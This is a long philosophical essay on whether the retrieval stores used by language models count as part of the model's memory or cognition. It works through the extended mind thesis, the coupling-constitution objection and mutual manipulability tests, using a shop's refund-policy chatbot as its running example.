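# Are Retrieval Stores Part of a Language Model's Cognition? The Coupling, Underived-Content and Cognitive-System Objections

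## Retrieval stores, model weights and the extended mind

The extended mind thesis is the view, in the philosophy of mind, that a person's memory and thinking can include objects outside the body, such as a notebook or a phone. *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, gave the thesis its best-known form with the example of Otto, a man whose notebook does for him what biological memory does for other people. Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, somewhat resemble Otto in that they often answer questions using text that other software fetches from a database. One could argue that if Otto's notebook is part of his memory, the database is part of the model's memory. Whether this follows depends on what the database does, what Clark and Chalmers claimed, and what "the model" means.

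### What a language model computes

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations with billions of numerical settings called weights. It takes in text as tokens, pieces that average about three-quarters of a word, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next, P(next token | text so far; θ), where θ stands for the weights. To get a whole answer, software repeatedly picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network on the result.

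During training, developers adjust a model's weights over a vast quantity of text so that the token that actually came next receives a higher probability. As a by-product, the weights come to carry a great deal of information. For example, a trained model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", although it contains no list of capitals. Parametric memory is what a model can recall from its weights alone. The weights normally stay fixed once the model is in use.

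The context window is the text that the network can take in at one time. Instructions, earlier turns of a conversation and pasted documents all have to fit into it. Trott explains in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"* that a plain language model is essentially stateless. It keeps no record of one run for use in the next, so any continuity has to come from outside. Supplying that continuity is one task of the harness, the ordinary software that assembles the model's input, runs searches and passes on the output. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe a model that can act in the world as a language model plus a harness.

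### One question on its way through a retrieval system

Suppose an online shop gives its customers a chat assistant. Last month the shop changed its refund policy to let customers return opened headphones within 45 days. A customer asks, "I've already opened my headphones, can I send them back?" The developer trained the model before the change, so its weights don't contain the new rule. The shop therefore uses retrieval-augmented generation, a technique that adds relevant documents to the model's input when a customer asks a question.

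Before any customer writes, software cuts the shop's documents into chunks, perhaps a paragraph each. An embedding model, which is a separate neural network, turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that serves as coordinates. Passages with similar meanings get coordinates near one another. The software saves the chunks and vectors together, and this collection is the retrieval store.

When the question arrives, the harness runs it through the same embedding model and looks for the chunks whose vectors are nearest. A common measure is the squared Euclidean distance, d(q, c) = Σ(qᵢ − cᵢ)², which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the question's vector q and the chunk's vector c. The wording doesn't have to match, so a paragraph about "unsealed audio products" can still be close to a question about opened headphones. The harness pastes the nearest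 chunks into a prompt with an instruction and the customer's question, then sends the prompt to the model. The model generates its reply token by token, with the 45-day rule now in its context window.

Without retrieval, the model computes P(answer | question; θ). With it, the model computes P(answer | instruction, chunks, question; θ). Only the input text changes, and the weights θ stay the same. Fine-tuning, the usual alternative, would train the model further to encode the policy in its weights.

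*ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) gives figures for a real system of this sort, Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. Its store holds 58 publications, a little under 980,000 words. Splitting them by paragraph produces 7,931 chunks, which average 156 tokens and are each represented by a vector of 1,536 numbers. A search by paragraph returns the 20 nearest chunks. The model therefore receives roughly 3,000 of the store's 1.24 million tokens, about 0.25%, which the search selects before the model runs.

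In some other systems, the model can request searches itself, several times during one task, and in some it can write new entries. Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, distinguish retrieval once per turn, as at the shop, from retrieval at every step of a model's reasoning. A fast store makes retrieval at every step practical. By their figures, a cloud database takes about 110 milliseconds to answer, while a store running inside the same program takes about 0.1 milliseconds.

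### Otto, Inga and the notebook

Clark and Chalmers lead up to Otto with the computer game Tetris, in which a player must judge whether a falling shape will fit a slot. The player can rotate the shape in imagination, which takes about a second by measurements they cite, or press a button that rotates it on the screen, which takes about 300 milliseconds in all. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that performs the same rotation. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and pressing the button runs the same computation outside the player's head.

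The parity principle comes from such cases. It holds that a part of the world is part of a cognitive process if it works as a process that we would accept without hesitation as part of a cognitive process if it went on in the head. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics, Clark restates the principle with the words "for that time", so that a thing can be part of a cognitive process temporarily. The principle leaves open how closely the outer process must resemble an inner one, and much of the later dispute is about this question.

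In Clark and Chalmers's thought experiment, Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. This is a dispositional belief, one that a person holds even when not thinking about it and that is available to guide action. Clark and Chalmers contend that Otto had such a belief too, and that the notebook entry was part of it. They add a Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, and so walks to 51st Street. On their account, he and Otto have different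 beliefs even though nothing in their heads differs.

The most common reply to Clark is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and forms a belief about the museum after reading it. Clark answers that Inga could be described the same way, as believing that her memory held the address, consulting it, and then coming to believe that the museum was on 53rd Street. Nobody describes Inga like that, because the extra step explains nothing, and Otto uses his notebook as unthinkingly as she uses her memory. Clark's answer depends on Otto using the notebook this way. If he leafed doubtfully through old notes, the two-step description would be the natural one.

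This is where Clark's conditions on the notebook come in. He calls them rough and ready:

- The resource is reliably available and typically invoked. Otto always has the notebook with him and will not say "I don't know" before he has looked.
- Otto more or less automatically endorses what he finds there, and trusts it about as much as a clear memory.
- The information is easily accessible as and when he needs it.

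Otto's notebook meets these conditions, but a book in Clark's home library does not. Clark also excluded Google on a phone, because people do not automatically believe what they find there. In the 1998 paper, Clark and Chalmers listed a further feature, that Otto had consciously endorsed each entry in the past, but they doubted that belief requires it, because people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception. They also expected borderline cases, writing that the word "belief" gradually ceases to apply as these features fade.

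### Influence, membership and belief

A person who calls a retrieval store "part of the model's memory" may be making any of three claims, and could easily offer evidence for one as if it supported another.

The most modest claim is that the store influences the model's answers. Experiments can settle this, and one by Khan and Lipizzi showed that access to a store changed what an agent did. The agent, a model working through a task in a loop, had a guard that checked the store before each action to see whether the agent had already done the same thing. Khan and Lipizzi fixed the time that memory could take up in each turn and varied only the speed of the store. At the fastest setting, the agent repeated none of its 12 actions. With a delay of 110 milliseconds, which left too little time for even one look-up, it repeated 7.2 on average.

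A stronger claim is that the store is part of a cognitive system. Mainen's *The Library Theorem* (2026) asserts that a language model with an indexed file store is a different cognitive system, and that it is wrong to describe it as a model with a tool. Khan and Lipizzi argue more cautiously that a fast store can serve as an agent's working memory, provided that the agent's loop actually consults it and that working memory is defined by its function. They do not claim that measuring speed or reliability could prove this, and they note that their results hold even if the reader rejects the philosophical claim. That seems right, and it means that the results cannot settle the philosophical question.

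The third claim is that entries in the store realise the system's dispositional beliefs. If so, the paragraph in the shop's files is the assistant's standing belief that customers have 45 days. Clark and Chalmers grant that thinking might extend into the world while all beliefs stay in the brain. A sheet of scrap paper, for example, could be part of a long multiplication without holding anybody's beliefs. They therefore use the case of Otto to argue separately that beliefs extend too. Entries that realise a system's beliefs must be part of that system, but being part of the system is not enough to make them beliefs.

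The critics do not deny the influence. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, the best known of them, deny that notebooks and similar aids are parts of human cognition, and so deny that the entries are beliefs. According to Clark, they accept that cognition could extend beyond the brain in some possible creature but hold that it does not in humans. They charge their opponents with a coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to infer that something is part of cognition because it influences cognition. One can also resist only the claim about belief. Smart and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the extended mind, say it is far from clear that talk of belief and knowledge suits their chatbot.

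### Whose memory would it be?

Saying that a store is part of a cognitive system does not specify which system. Trott makes a related complaint that, if a model gets its sums right because it has a calculator, the phrase "LLMs can do X" does not identify what has the ability.

One candidate is the weights alone, a file of numbers that a company can copy to any number of machines and use to serve every customer at once. Another is a single running instance, meaning the weights at work on one conversation. An instance need not stay on one machine. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares it to the shopping cart on a large retail site, which stays the same cart for the customer although computers in several places maintain it. Chalmers has recently asked what people are talking to when they talk to a language model. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists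 the options Chalmers considers: the model, the hardware instance, the virtual instance and the thread that links the stages of a conversation. According to the abstract of Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, Chalmers favours a virtual entity tied to such a thread. The remaining candidate is the model, harness and store together.

The shop's assistant shows how much the choice matters. If "knows the refund policy" means only "has what it needs to state the current policy correctly", the sentence "the model knows the refund policy" is evaluated as follows.

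| What "the model" refers to | Before the customer asks | During the answer | After the conversation has closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | False | False | False |
| One running instance | False | True, once the policy is in its context window | The instance no longer exists |
| Model, harness and store together | True | True | True |

If the shop cuts the period to 30 days tonight and replaces the file, the assembly will give a different answer tomorrow, even though no weights have changed. Someone who takes the weights to be the owner will say the shop has edited a document the model may later read, while someone who takes the assembly to be the owner can say the shop has altered the system's memory.

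The bottom row is easy to establish, however, because a store is part of any assembly defined to include it, just as a roof rack is part of a car-with-roof-rack. One still has to argue that the assembly is a cognitive system and that the store does some of its cognitive work. Otto is at least an obvious thinker to begin from, a man who would still be there if he lost his notebook, but it is less obvious what plays his part in the case of the shop's assistant.

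### The extended and embedded views

The extended view holds that some external resources are parts of a cognitive system. Its main rival, the embedded view, holds that cognition stays inside the system but depends heavily on external resources. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Extended Cognition* (2019) describes the embedded view as the more conservative of the two. Both predict that Otto will be lost without his notebook and that the shop's assistant will get the refund period wrong if its retrieval store fails. They differ over where to draw the boundary, so evidence of how badly a system copes without its store does not favour either.

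For that reason, many descriptions of retrieval fit both the embedded and the extended view. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of memory and other supports for language models, holds that a store turns a problem of recall into one of recognition, because the model no longer has to recover past information from its weights and only has to recognise and use what the search returns. This sounds like the embedded view, with the store reshaping the task and the model doing the interpreting, but a defender of the extended view could accept the same description and call the model and store one system.

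Clark and Chalmers rest their case for the wider boundary largely on simplicity. They argue that Otto uses his notebook in nearly everything he does, so mentioning it in every explanation of his actions is redundant. A defender of the embedded view can answer that mentioning the notebook is no longer redundant if it gets wet or someone tampers with it, because the explanation must then distinguish Otto's contribution from the notebook's.

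We can assess the objections to retrieval stores without first deciding whether language models have minds. That question is wide open. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the dispute to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are, and Goldstein and Levinstein, who rebut several sceptical arguments against ascribing beliefs to such models, still call the data indecisive. The objections can instead be put conditionally, by asking whether the store is part of what does the thinking if a model does some thinking when it generates an answer. A reader who doubts that models think can still judge whether the inference is sound. If models do not think at all, then neither the store nor the weights are part of their thinking, and there is no special case against the store.

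Smart and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to replace "cognitive" with "computational" and ask whether retrieval belongs to an extended computation. This works well for the coupling objection, since a thing can influence a computation without being part of it. It works less well for the objection that cognition must have underived content, meaning that does not depend on anyone's convention or interpretation. That objection concerns what makes a process cognitive, so a reader who doubts that models think will have to consider it on the assumption that they do.

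## The charge that causal coupling is mistaken for constitution

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* (2010) with a joke at Clark's expense. They ask why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and have Clark answer, "Because it was coupled to the mathematician."

When a mathematician does a sum on paper, her hand moves the pencil, and the marks it leaves affect what she writes next. This reliable causal interaction is called coupling. Constitution is the relation of being part of what makes up a thing or process. Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of inferring constitution from coupling. Their counterexample is a motor neuron, which makes a muscle contract by releasing a chemical at the junction between them. The neuron is not part of the muscle, and the release of the chemical is not part of the contraction.

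A defender of the extended view can accept all this, because the view makes Otto's brain and notebook parts of a larger system, rather than making the notebook part of his brain. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, observes that neuron and muscle also belong to one neuromuscular system. But larger systems are easy to find, and the one that answers the shop's customers also includes the computers' cooling fans. The dispute is over the step from "this process interacts with a cognitive process" to "this process is part of a cognitive process". Adams and Aizawa, in *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, trace the extended view to that step and to neglect of the mark of the cognitive, a criterion that would separate cognitive processes from all others.

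### The inference in steps

As Adams and Aizawa reconstruct it, the argument about Otto runs as follows:

1. Otto is a cognitive agent.
2. Otto and his notebook interact reliably. He always has it with him, uses it often and trusts the entries.
3. Therefore the notebook is part of Otto's memory. *(This does not follow from 1 and 2.)*

The corresponding argument about the shop's assistant would be:

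1. A language model does some thinking when it generates an answer.
2. The model and the retrieval store interact reliably. The harness searches the store for every question, and the passages it finds change the answer.
3. Therefore the store is part of what does the thinking. *(This does not follow from 1 and 2.)*

Each argument needs a further premise, that whatever interacts with a thinker in this way is part of what thinks. Adding it makes the argument valid, and the dispute is then over whether the premise is true. Adams and Aizawa object that, by the same reasoning, a rock would be part of a person's memory if she always carried it, used it a lot and trusted it implicitly. The comparison is a little unfair to Clark, because his conditions are about retrieving information, such as addresses, which a rock doesn't contain.

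Clark and Chalmers also rely on the premise that information counts as a belief because of the role it plays. They use Otto's constant reliance on his notebook as evidence that its entry about the museum plays this role. This argument is not fallacious, although a critic can deny that such a role is enough for belief, or that the notebook plays it. Someone who argues that a retrieval store is part of a model's memory needs a similar premise about what makes information part of memory, and the fact that the store changes the model's answers does not provide one.

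### What the charge needs as support

Adams and Aizawa's charge has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that coupling alone does not entail constitution. One counterexample is enough to prove this, and The Bounds of Cognition (2010), a blog on which Aizawa defends the pair's position, repeats two from their earlier work. The metal strip in a thermostat expands as the room warms up, and this affects the heater, but only the strip expands. The heart pumps blood to the kidney, but only the kidney filters it. Clark accepts the weak charge and says that probably nobody ever denied it. Aizawa, in *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited*, agrees that people widely recognise the simplest coupling arguments as fallacious, but thinks that advocates of extended cognition underestimate how often such arguments still appear.

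According to the strong charge, no coupling, however close, is enough to make a thing part of cognition, because that depends on the thing's own nature. Counterexamples cannot prove this, since the thermostat shows only that one kind of coupling is insufficient. The strong charge needs a theory of which natures qualify and evidence that notebooks and databases lack them. Adams and Aizawa concede that cognitive psychology has no well-established theory of this kind. They propose that cognition must involve underived content and consist of the right kinds of causal process, which on present evidence occur in brains and not in tools.

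Adams and Aizawa's evidence about causal processes concerned people and the devices of the time, and it applies poorly to language models. They argued that devices such as personal computers and DVD players process information differently from brains, which is why brains can handle language and these devices cannot. Computers that run language models now handle language well. A critic could instead distinguish the network, which can write a sentence, from the database, which cannot do so on its own. Adams and Aizawa also argued that tools are artefacts, which can be made of any material and work in any number of ways, whereas the brain may be a natural kind, a class whose members share a real underlying nature. That argument cannot separate a model's weights from its retrieval store, because both are artefacts.

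### Clark's reply

Clark (2010), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, answers the joke about the pencil with one about a neuron in V4, a visual area of the brain. Why did the V4 neuron think that there was a spiral pattern? Because it was coupled to the monkey. This is just as absurd, yet the neuron is certainly part of the monkey's visual system. The absurdity comes from the idea that a single neuron thinks, and we can count the neuron as part of a thinking system without believing that.

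According to Clark, coupling was meant to show that the notebook has become part of a cognitive system, which he calls incorporation, rather than something the system merely uses. It was not meant to make the notebook itself "cognitive", a description he finds almost unintelligible when applied to a part. A part need not share the properties of the whole. Even if every moral agent must be able to reason about the good of others, the agent's parts need not be able to. Likewise, no single weight in a language model thinks, so we cannot exclude the shop's file merely because a paragraph in a file does not think.

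Clark adds that even his critics need coupling. If they found a satisfactory mark of the cognitive and some part had it, something would still have to determine which system, if any, the part belonged to. Clark cannot see what could do so except coupling at some point in the part's history. This is a practical question for retrieval stores. Suppose the shop's files also serve a second model, from another developer, which answers emails. The records are the same whichever model receives them, so only their connections to the models could determine whether they belong to the chat assistant, the email system or both.

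The reply shows that a store need not think to be part of a cognitive system, but it does not show that any particular store is part of one. The customer's message also reaches the model every time and shapes every answer, yet it seems to be something the assistant responds to rather than part of the assistant. To distinguish the store from the message, Clark has to rely on his conditions about availability, trust and access, and someone has to check each retrieval system against them. Clark also says that he and Chalmers claimed only that minds would extend in some easily imagined circumstances, and left open how often this happens. One can therefore accept that Otto's notebook is part of his mind and still deny that the shop's store is part of the assistant.

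### Aizawa's answer

Aizawa responds that he and Adams would have avoided talk of cognitive objects in The Bounds of Cognition if they had known that Clark found such talk unintelligible. He says their original charge was about processes, as the thermostat and kidney examples show. He also asks whether it is unintelligible to call the brain's left hemisphere cognitive. That description is intelligible, so Clark probably overstated his complaint, but the example doesn't show that every part of a cognitive system must be cognitive in this sense.

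Putting the charge in terms of processes improves it, because we can then ask where the thinking takes place without asking whether a notebook thinks. Applied to the shop, the charge would be that the network computes next-token probabilities while the retrieval store supplies it with text, much as the heart supplies the kidney with blood.

Whether something is part of a process or only causally connected to it depends on which process is meant. Filtration takes place in the kidney, but circulation takes place in the heart and the blood vessels as well. The network alone computes next-token probabilities, but answering a customer from the shop's current policy also involves a search. Choosing which of these two is the cognitive process already settles whether the search is part of it, even though the causal connections are the same either way.

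### Do the sciences need the distinction?

Don Ross and James Ladyman, two philosophers of science, doubt that mature sciences distinguish between coupling and constitution. *The Extended Mind and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) recounts their argument that the distinction relies on picturing the world as a container full of small things that knock against one another. The standard example of constitution is water, which people say consists of H₂O molecules. Ross and Ladyman reply that wetness and conductivity come from processes that take time, however briefly, and that no arrangement of molecules at a single instant has these properties. They conclude that physicists have no use for saying that the molecules "constitute" water as opposed to causing its properties.

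Ross and Ladyman's second example is economics, where two models of the same market may divide variables into internal and external differently because they serve different purposes. They expect a mature science of cognition to work the same way. Kersten (2016), in *The Alleged Coupling-Constitution Fallacy and the Mature Sciences*, quotes their conclusion that there is no general fact about what is a cognitive system, and that modellers should draw boundaries wherever doing so best captures the phenomena. On Ross and Ladyman's view, an engineer who wants to know why the shop's assistant quoted an old refund period can correctly treat the store as an input to the network, and a manager who compares the assistant with human staff can correctly treat the whole assembly as one unit.

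This defence seriously weakens the extended view. If there is no general fact about where cognitive systems end, Adams and Aizawa are wrong to insist that the store is outside, but nobody can insist that it is inside either. Physics and economics are also doubtful guides here. Physiologists do distinguish the kidney's filtering from the heart's pumping, and biologists can test whether something is a component, for example by interfering with it and observing the whole.

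Kersten uses Rush Hour, a puzzle in which players slide toy vehicles around a board, to defend the idea that some cases have a factual answer. One player might work out the moves in her head, while another repeatedly shifts the vehicles and looks at what has opened up. Kersten argues that the second player's cognitive system includes the board. Which method each player uses is a matter of fact, but a defender of the embedded view can agree that the second player solves the puzzle by moving the vehicles and still describe the board as an aid. The example therefore doesn't settle where the player's cognitive system ends.

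*Dissolving the Causal-Constitution Fallacy* proposes a less drastic option, "diachronic constitution", which keeps constitution but lets it unfold over time. This would remove one reason for excluding retrieval. In the shop's system, the search finishes before the model starts its reply, which makes it look like an earlier cause. If a process can have successive stages as its parts, the search could still be one of them. Coming early isn't enough to make it a part, though, since the customer's typing also comes early.

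### Could some coupling be enough?

Kagan and Lassiter (2013), whom Piredda quotes, find a gap in the case for the strong charge. Adams and Aizawa stress that coupling and constitution are distinct relations, but one property can guarantee another even if the two are distinct. Having kidneys is a different property from being a chordate (a member of the group that includes the vertebrates), but that difference alone doesn't prevent the first from guaranteeing the second. Similarly, some special kind of coupling might guarantee constitution. The distinction alone therefore doesn't establish the strong charge, although this point doesn't identify any coupling that would be enough.

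Piredda thinks that defenders of the extended view should stop denying the inference and adopt it as their thesis. Individualism is the doctrine that a person's psychological states depend only on what is inside her. Once we give it up, Piredda argues, we can find the boundaries of cognitive systems by looking at coupling, which is what the extended view always proposed. She combines this with Clark's minimal mark of the cognitive, on which a process is cognitive if it supports intelligent behaviour. To avoid letting in too much, she also requires the coupling to be reliable and lasting, and the thinker to produce outputs that come back as inputs, as when Otto writes something down and later reads it.

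With these additions, Piredda accepts the weak charge, since she no longer treats coupling alone as sufficient. Her version has the merit of stating its premises, but a critic who still believes in individualism has little reason to grant them. The word "supports" also brings back the original problem, because a power supply supports intelligent behaviour too. Her condition about outputs does at least distinguish usefully between retrieval systems. The shop's assistant reads files that the staff wrote and adds nothing to them, so its store fails the condition, but an agent that saves notes and later reads them back could meet it.

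### Memory that answers in 100 microseconds

Khan and Lipizzi built agents that read and write their own stores. Their argument that a store can be extended working memory has roughly these steps:

1. People who build agents already call the context window an agent's working memory, because of the function it serves.
2. A store serves the same function if reading and writing it costs almost nothing compared with a step of reasoning, and if the agent's loop consults it and acts on the result.
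3. A store inside the agent's own program answers in about 100 microseconds, whereas a step of reasoning takes about a second.
4. In the experiment on repeated actions, the loop consulted such a store and acted on the result.
5. Therefore the store in that experiment functioned as extended working memory.

Speed only makes a store "eligible", in Khan and Lipizzi's terms. Whether the label applies also depends on how the designer has set up the loop. Khan and Lipizzi deny the label to another of their own systems, a trip-planning agent with an equally fast store. That agent saved as many as 17 notes but read the store only once per run, retrieving at most eight notes, so it sometimes failed to report facts it had saved.

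They measure eligibility by the number of look-ups that an agent can afford in one step of reasoning:

f_max = (β / (1 − β)) × (r / c)

Here r is the time that a step of reasoning takes, c is the time that a look-up takes, including turning the query into a vector, and β is the largest share of the total time that memory may take. Suppose that r is one second and β is 0.1. A fast store with an embedding model on the same machine takes about 0.117 milliseconds per look-up, so the agent has time for about 953 look-ups per step. If the designer swaps the embedding model for one across a network, a look-up takes about 202 milliseconds and the agent has time for only 0.55. The store is then no longer eligible, although it hasn't changed. It would become eligible again if the language model took twice as long over each step.

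Khan and Lipizzi accept that eligibility depends on the thinker's pace, because they regard working memory as a role relative to that pace. Pace is a sensible test of what sort of memory something is, but an odd test of whether it is part of the thinker, since it implies that a model could acquire a new part by slowing down. They also describe the networked store as an external tool, but classify Otto's notebook, which takes seconds to consult, far longer than a cloud database, as extended long-term memory. If something that slow can be part of Otto, speed cannot be what separates parts from tools.

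Their experiment on repeated actions has the same limitation. The agent sorted 24 security alerts, half of which were reworded duplicates. Slowing the store never changed what a look-up returned, so the agent repeated work only because some checks didn't happen. This is good evidence that the checks were useful, but the embedded view predicts the same result. In addition, ordinary code made the checks and blocked the repeats, so if the store was part of any memory, it was part of the whole agent's memory, not the model's.

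Khan and Lipizzi base their claim on sameness of function. In *Extended cognition and constitution*, Kirchhoff argues that such arguments either let in too much or reach an impasse over grain, meaning how much detail two processes must share to count as playing the same role. Both problems arise here. If the role is "supplies information within one step of reasoning", the store and the context window both play it, but so does the computer's clock. Described in more detail, the store and the context window differ, because the network takes in everything in its context window, while the store returns only a few records that match a query. Khan and Lipizzi openly choose the coarser description and make their conclusion conditional on it. The difference between 100 microseconds and the 100 milliseconds of a networked store gives no reason to prefer that description, so speed alone supports only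 the claim that the coupling is useful.

### An index that saves reading

*The Library Theorem* appeals to capacity instead of speed. Mainen treats one context window's worth of text as a page. Finding one item among N pages in random order takes (N + 1)/2 page reads on average. With an index in which each entry branches to b others, it takes at most ⌈log_b N⌉ + 1 reads. For 1,000 pages and a b of 10, that is about 500 reads without the index and at most 4 with it.

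Mainen tested the prediction by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, look up random strings. With 500 items on 50 pages, the model typically read 21 pages without an index and one page with an index. When Mainen scrambled the index, accuracy fell from 94% to 58%, which shows that the model was relying on it. GPT-5.4, a newer model, needed only five reads without an index when the pages were in order, so the advantage of an index depends partly on how well the model can search without one.

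The philosophical conclusion, that the indexed store partly constitutes the system's reasoning capacity, depends on these premises:

1. An indexed store plays the same functional role as a larger context window would, because it makes relevant information available.
2. By the parity principle, whatever plays that role is part of the cognitive process.
3. The model and the index together retrieve information at a cost that neither could achieve alone.
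4. The model actually consults the store.

The mathematics supports only the third premise. The fourth is a serious qualification, because Mainen holds that a model which ignores its index is not an extended system, and this happened in the tests. With encyclopedia facts and a two-level index, accuracy fell from 90% at 100 items to 27% at 200. In 22 of the 30 trials at the larger size, the model used up its token allowance, mostly generating answers from its weights instead of looking them up. Mainen attributes this to the familiarity of the facts. But the same model got every answer right with 200 encyclopedia items and a one-level index, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

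Added capacity shows that the abilities of the combination depend on both parts. In that modest sense, a ladder partly constitutes the height that a person on it can reach, but it does none of the climbing. The theorem would also apply to Clark's home library if somebody catalogued it, since Clark would then find a passage in fewer steps. But by Clark's own conditions, a book in that library is not part of his memory, so a gain in capacity is not enough for constitution even on the extended view. The argument for constitution has to come from the first two premises. The first is open to question on Mainen's own account of the system, in which information in the store can affect the model only after it enters the context window. A larger window would already contain that information, whereas the store still has to deliver it.

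## Testing whether a store is a component: the Digital Andy experiment

Speed and capacity measure how useful a store is, but an aid outside the system can be useful too. Showing that a store is part of the system requires evidence that would be different if the store were only an aid. Biologists often need such evidence, because many things affect an organ or a behaviour without belonging to the mechanism behind it. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, based a test called mutual manipulability on how biologists obtain this evidence, and other philosophers have since applied the test to the extended mind.

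### Mutual manipulability

Roughly, a thing is a component if changing it changes what the whole does, and setting the whole to work changes what the thing does. Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists’ Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, gives Craver's definition in full. The activity of a thing X is a component of the activity of a system S if and only if:

1. X's activity is part of S's activity, which Krickel takes to mean that it happens within the same region of space and time.
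2. An ideal intervention on X's activity changes S's activity, and an ideal intervention on S's activity changes X's.

An ideal intervention changes one thing and affects the other, if at all, only through that change. Krickel's example is a mouse that has to find a platform hidden under cloudy water. Interfering with its hippocampus, a brain region that maps space, changes how it swims, and putting it in the pool changes what the hippocampus does. Its stomach is inside the mouse and digesting throughout the swim, so the stomach meets the first condition but not the second.

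Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, describes two real experiments that fit together in this way. The first, from the 1960s, was top-down, meaning that researchers engaged the whole animal and observed one of its parts. They held a vibrating probe against monkeys' skin and found neurons in a touch area of the brain that fired in time with the vibration. The second, from 1998, was bottom-up, meaning that researchers changed a part and observed the effect on the whole animal. Another team trained monkeys to judge which of two vibrations was faster, then replaced one vibration with electrical stimulation of those neurons, and the monkeys did just as well as before. Together, the results are good evidence that the neurons are components of the mechanism for telling vibrations apart.

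Kaplan recommends the test for the dispute about extended minds because neither side has to accept the other's theory of what cognition is. He also uses it to separate components from background conditions, which a process needs but which are not part of it. These are some of his cases:

| Case | Does changing it change the activity? | Does the activity change it? | Kaplan's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
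| Gravity, when a person reaches for a target | Yes, reaches become less accurate | No | Background condition |
| The wall that a gecko climbs | Yes, some surfaces give a stronger grip | No | Background condition |
| Swirls of water that a tuna makes with its tail and uses to gain speed | Yes, very probably | Yes | Component |
| Otto's notebook | Yes, a wrong address sends him to the wrong street | Yes, because he rewrites entries | Component, provisionally |

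Kaplan is inconsistent about things that fail the test. He says that passing is sufficient but not necessary for being a component, so a thing that fails could still be one, yet he excludes the gecko's wall because it fails. Craver's definition, as Krickel gives it, does allow such exclusions.

### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter object to the top-down half of the test. Nobody can change what a whole does without changing what some of its parts do, so an intervention on the whole also acts directly on at least one part. This makes the intervention "fat-handed" and so not ideal. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that Craver's account then implies either that nothing is ever a component in his sense or that being a component is a form of causation. Craver can't accept the second option, because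 he holds that components do not cause the activities they make up.

For example, a researcher sets the shop's assistant to work by sending it a question, which the harness passes straight to the embedding model and the search. The question doesn't affect the store by first changing the assistant's answering.

One repair treats fat-handedness as evidence of constitution. *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, by Şerban and Holm, describes researchers who cannot break the link between a mechanism and its components and so infer constitution as the best explanation. Krickel points out that this is always an inference, since nobody can try every possible intervention, and that it identifies sets of components but leaves open what makes any one of them a component. The repair is therefore not much help in deciding whether a retrieval store in particular is a component.

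Krickel's own repair divides the activity into phases. A part is a component if an earlier phase of the activity affects it and it affects a later phase. Both are causal relations between separate events, so researchers can test them as they would any other causal relation. The part is still not a cause of the whole activity, because it causes only a later phase.

At the shop, a customer asks a question, the search runs, and the model writes a reply. The question affects the search and the search affects the reply, so the search is a component of answering the customer. But it is only an earlier cause of the model's generation of the reply, which starts after the search has finished. The result would be different if the model began to reply, requested a search and then continued using what the search returned, because the search would then fall between two phases of the model's own activity.

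*From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* interprets mutual manipulability more strictly, as a case of continuous reciprocal causation, where two things keep affecting each other. A single search followed by a single reply doesn't fit this, but an agent that searches, reads, revises its query and searches again comes closer.

### Editing a record and asking a question

The bottom-up half of the test is easy to carry out on a store. Someone at the shop could change "45 days" to "30 days" in the stored paragraph, ask about opened headphones, and see whether the assistant's answer changes to 30 days. She could also delete the paragraph and see whether the answer is that the information is unavailable or something made up from the assistant's weights.

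Editing the refund paragraph would have a specific effect on the answers, whereas cutting the power would stop them all. Krickel discusses a proposal by Hewitson, Kaplan and Sutton to use this kind of difference to separate components from background conditions. Damaging a person's heart would stop her from completing words in a psychology test, but no adjustment to it would produce finer changes in how she completes them. By this measure, the refund paragraph is more like a component than the power supply is. But the customer's question also has specific effects, so specificity doesn't distinguish the store from the input.

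For the top-down half of the experiment, a researcher would ask the assistant different questions and record which chunks the search returned. A question about headphones should bring up the refund paragraph, and one about delivery should bring up something else. The search therefore behaves differently depending on what the assistant is doing, but the stored text doesn't change when it is read. A thousand questions about refunds would leave the refund paragraph as it was, just as the gecko leaves the wall unchanged by crossing it.

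Whether the store passes depends on what has to change. Craver's definition is about activities, and the neurons in the touch experiments passed because their firing changed. The search passes by that standard. In the gecko's case, Kaplan looks for a change in the wall itself, and the refund paragraph fails by that stricter standard. But answering a question doesn't change a language model's weights either, so anyone who excludes the paragraph for this reason would also have to exclude the weights, even though they are part of the model.

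Otto is in a similar position when he only reads his notebook on his walk to the museum. Kaplan counts the notebook as a component because Otto would rewrite it during other memory tasks. An agent that saves notes and later revises them resembles Otto in this respect, and its store would meet even the stricter standard.

### The customer, the prompt and a public search engine

Gillett et al. (2022) describe cognitive bloat, the worry that once cognition can extend beyond the skin and skull, a cognitive system may grow to include everything that affects it. A test for components should prevent this, so it matters what besides the store would pass it.

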